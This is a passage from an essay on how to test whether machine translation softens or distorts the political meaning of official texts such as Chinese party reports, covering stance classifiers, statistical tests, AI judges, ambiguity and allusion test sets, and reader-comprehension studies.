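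In an earlier study, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) ran sentiment classifiers on the output of three translation models in five languages. They found shifts, but none consistent enough to call a bias. Sentiment is a cruder property than stance, because a sentence can support or mock a government whether its tone is gloomy or cheerful.

A stance test also misses a good deal. "Carry the struggle against corruption through to the end" and "keep up efforts against corruption" both oppose corruption, so a system could remove *douzheng* ("struggle") from an entire congress report and still pass. The test is better suited to catching reversals, such as "recognises" in place of "acknowledges", or a Kremlin statement translated as praise for Ukraine.

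### Unreliable judges

Software usually has to label the stance of so many sentences, and a classifier may be more accurate in one language than in another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a translation is perfect and 200 sentences are critical in both languages. The classifier overlooks 5% of the critical sentences in Chinese and 15% in English, independently of each other, and makes no other mistakes. On average, 28.5 sentences will seem to change from critical to neutral and 8.5 from neutral to critical. McNemar's test then gives

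(28.5 − 8.5)² / (28.5 + 8.5) ≈ 10.8

which is almost as strong a result as the genuine shift in the earlier example. The same difficulty affects Kabir and colleagues' figures on label drift.

Training can reduce the gap between languages. *Zero-shot cross-lingual stance detection via adversarial language adaptation* describes a classifier that learns to judge stance while making it hard for a second network to tell which language the text is in. The researchers tested it in English, French, German and Italian. With official prose, a classifier must also work out what the stance is about. *Multilingual Target-Stance Extraction* (2025) sets the task of predicting both the target and the stance. A communiqué that condemns unnamed "external forces" would be a hard case.

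A sentiment classifier's training data also affects how well it works on official texts. Zhang, Beard and colleagues trained theirs on tweets and dropped the category "official report" because it concerned COVID-19 and they were also studying novels. The nine remaining categories include "joking" and "thankful", which are of little use for analysing a communiqué.

A tester can avoid comparing texts in different languages by translating a text into another language and back. Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues, in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, sent English texts through eight other languages and back so that the same tools could analyse both versions. With loaded terms, however, the second translation can hide errors in the first. If "struggle" became a mild Chinese word and the translation back happened to restore "struggle", the test would not detect the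 change.

Rewording a text without translating it is a useful control. *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models* (2026) compares the effect of translating test items about stereotypes with the effect of rewording them in the same language. If a stance classifier's output changes as often after an English paraphrase as after a translation, the classifier may be at fault. Testers can also estimate the classifier's errors in each language directly by asking bilingual people to label a few hundred sentences in both.

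Language models increasingly judge translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, compares measures of translation quality against human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. AI judges agreed with people better than the older measures did, so the paper uses them throughout. Its judge scores fluency and accuracy separately, then averages the two.

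Averaging accuracy and fluency scores is reasonable for most texts, but it can reward softening. If a judge gave "military struggle" 100 for accuracy and 70 for fluency, and "military work" 80 and 100, the softened version would average 90 and the accurate one 85. A judge that shared the translator's preference for smooth English might not even deduct the 20 points for accuracy. For political wording, the two scores should be kept separate. The judge should come from a different developer than the translator and answer a specific question, such as whether the translation is weaker than the original. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, compares the errors that AI judges mark with those that experts mark. An AI judge of connotation would need the same check before anyone relied on it.

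Experts disagree about connotation, sometimes for good reason, since *douzheng* is more painful for some Chinese readers than for others. An average of their ratings wouldn't represent any actual reader, so it would be better to report the spread and say who the raters were.

*PaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating Buddhist scriptures, measures how much three human translators differ from one another and expresses a machine's deviation as a multiple of that difference. A value below 1 is within the usual range of human disagreement, and a value above 2 is well outside it. The benchmark uses embeddings, which are too coarse for single terms, but testers could apply the same principle to ratings of how strong each term is. If independent translators chose "struggle", "fight" and "battle", a model could use any of them without penalty, while "efforts" would count as a deviation. The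 translators would have to be independent because official translators would add "work" and "endeavors" to the accepted range.

### A fuller test for official texts

A better test would combine several measurements, because a system can be even-handed and still strip the political meaning from every term, or keep every slogan and still favor one side's reading of a disputed clause. Some of these measurements already exist.

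| What to test | What exists | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Shafiabadi and Yvon's tests | Using them on communiqués, laws and party reports |
| Equal treatment of political sides | Comparisons of translation quality between parties, and questions about disputes with the countries swapped | Translating swapped sentences and rating their strength |
| Ambiguity | Lawyers' comparisons of treaty texts | A scored set of sentences with known readings |
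| Allusion | Scholars' studies of particular phrases | A scored set with acknowledged allusions and decoys |
| Readers' conclusions | Reading-comprehension tests of machine translation | Questions about what a government intends |

To test for equal treatment, the tester would write sentences in which one government threatens or accuses another, then swap the governments to make a second version. This keeps the subject matter constant, unlike Lerner and Yvon's comparison of parties. Bilingual raters who don't know the purpose of the test would judge whether each translation was weaker than its source. McNemar's test works on these pairs too. If a system softened only the American threat in 30 pairs and only the Russian one in 10, the test statistic would be (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, which is good evidence of bias. Pairs where it softened both threats wouldn't affect that result, but they would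 count towards a separate score for smoothing.

This method works less well for set phrases. A promise to "dare to struggle" would sound absurd coming from an American president, and a model might translate the sentence oddly for that reason alone. For such phrases, the tester can instead check whether a model translates a recurring term the same way each time, as Zhang did by hand for the official Spanish translations of the congress reports.

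To test whether a translation preserves ambiguity, bilingual lawyers or diplomats would list the possible readings of each source sentence, and other bilinguals would do the same for the translation without seeing the first list. The English text of Resolution 242 can be read as requiring withdrawal from all or only some of the occupied territories. A translation that says "all the territories" allows only the first reading, so it fails. If the target language forces a choice, a translation could pass by giving the other reading in a note. Models have probably seen many translations of Resolution 242, so the test set should consist mainly of new sentences with the same structure.

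Allusions need more caution, because giving a model a mark for each one it finds rewards it for reporting allusions that aren't there. The test set should include only allusions that the drafters or official commentators have acknowledged, mixed with similar sentences that contain none. The threefold "must" in the 2022 congress report would qualify because party media have connected it with Mao's 1949 speech, but the *douzheng* phrase that resembles a 1977 headline would not. The tester would count both the allusions that the model's notes explained correctly and those it invented.

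The most informative part would be asking readers what they had learned. Freitag and colleagues mention two older methods that could serve as models. In one, people answer reading-comprehension questions about a machine translation. In the other, they fill gaps in a reference translation, using the machine translation as a hint. For a communiqué, the questions would be political, such as whether the government is announcing a new policy, whether "struggle" is a stock phrase or the speaker's own choice, and whether the text names the country it is criticising.

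Chinese readers would answer the questions after reading the original, and English readers after reading one of three versions chosen at random: a close translation, the same translation with notes, or a plain one. The aim would be to see whether both groups reach the same conclusions about what the government has said, not to make readers in London feel what officials in Beijing feel, which Newmark rightly thought hopeless. To have a reasonable chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% correct answers, a tester would need roughly 100 readers for each version.

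People in the two countries also differ in what they know about Chinese politics, which could account for much of the gap. Adding a group of bilinguals, randomly assigned to read either the Chinese or the English, would help separate the effect of the translation from that of background knowledge. Bilinguals would still be an unusual group, since many could guess the Chinese term behind the English.

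Any such test will become less reliable once developers start aiming at it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a report on a major annual translation competition by its organisers, warns that developers had optimised some systems for the measures used to rank them, and that human evaluation "remains indispensable". A model could easily learn to preserve the meaning of the 200 slogans in a published test and still soften others. Testers should therefore keep some of the sentences private and replace them regularly, which isn't difficult because governments publish new official texts every day.
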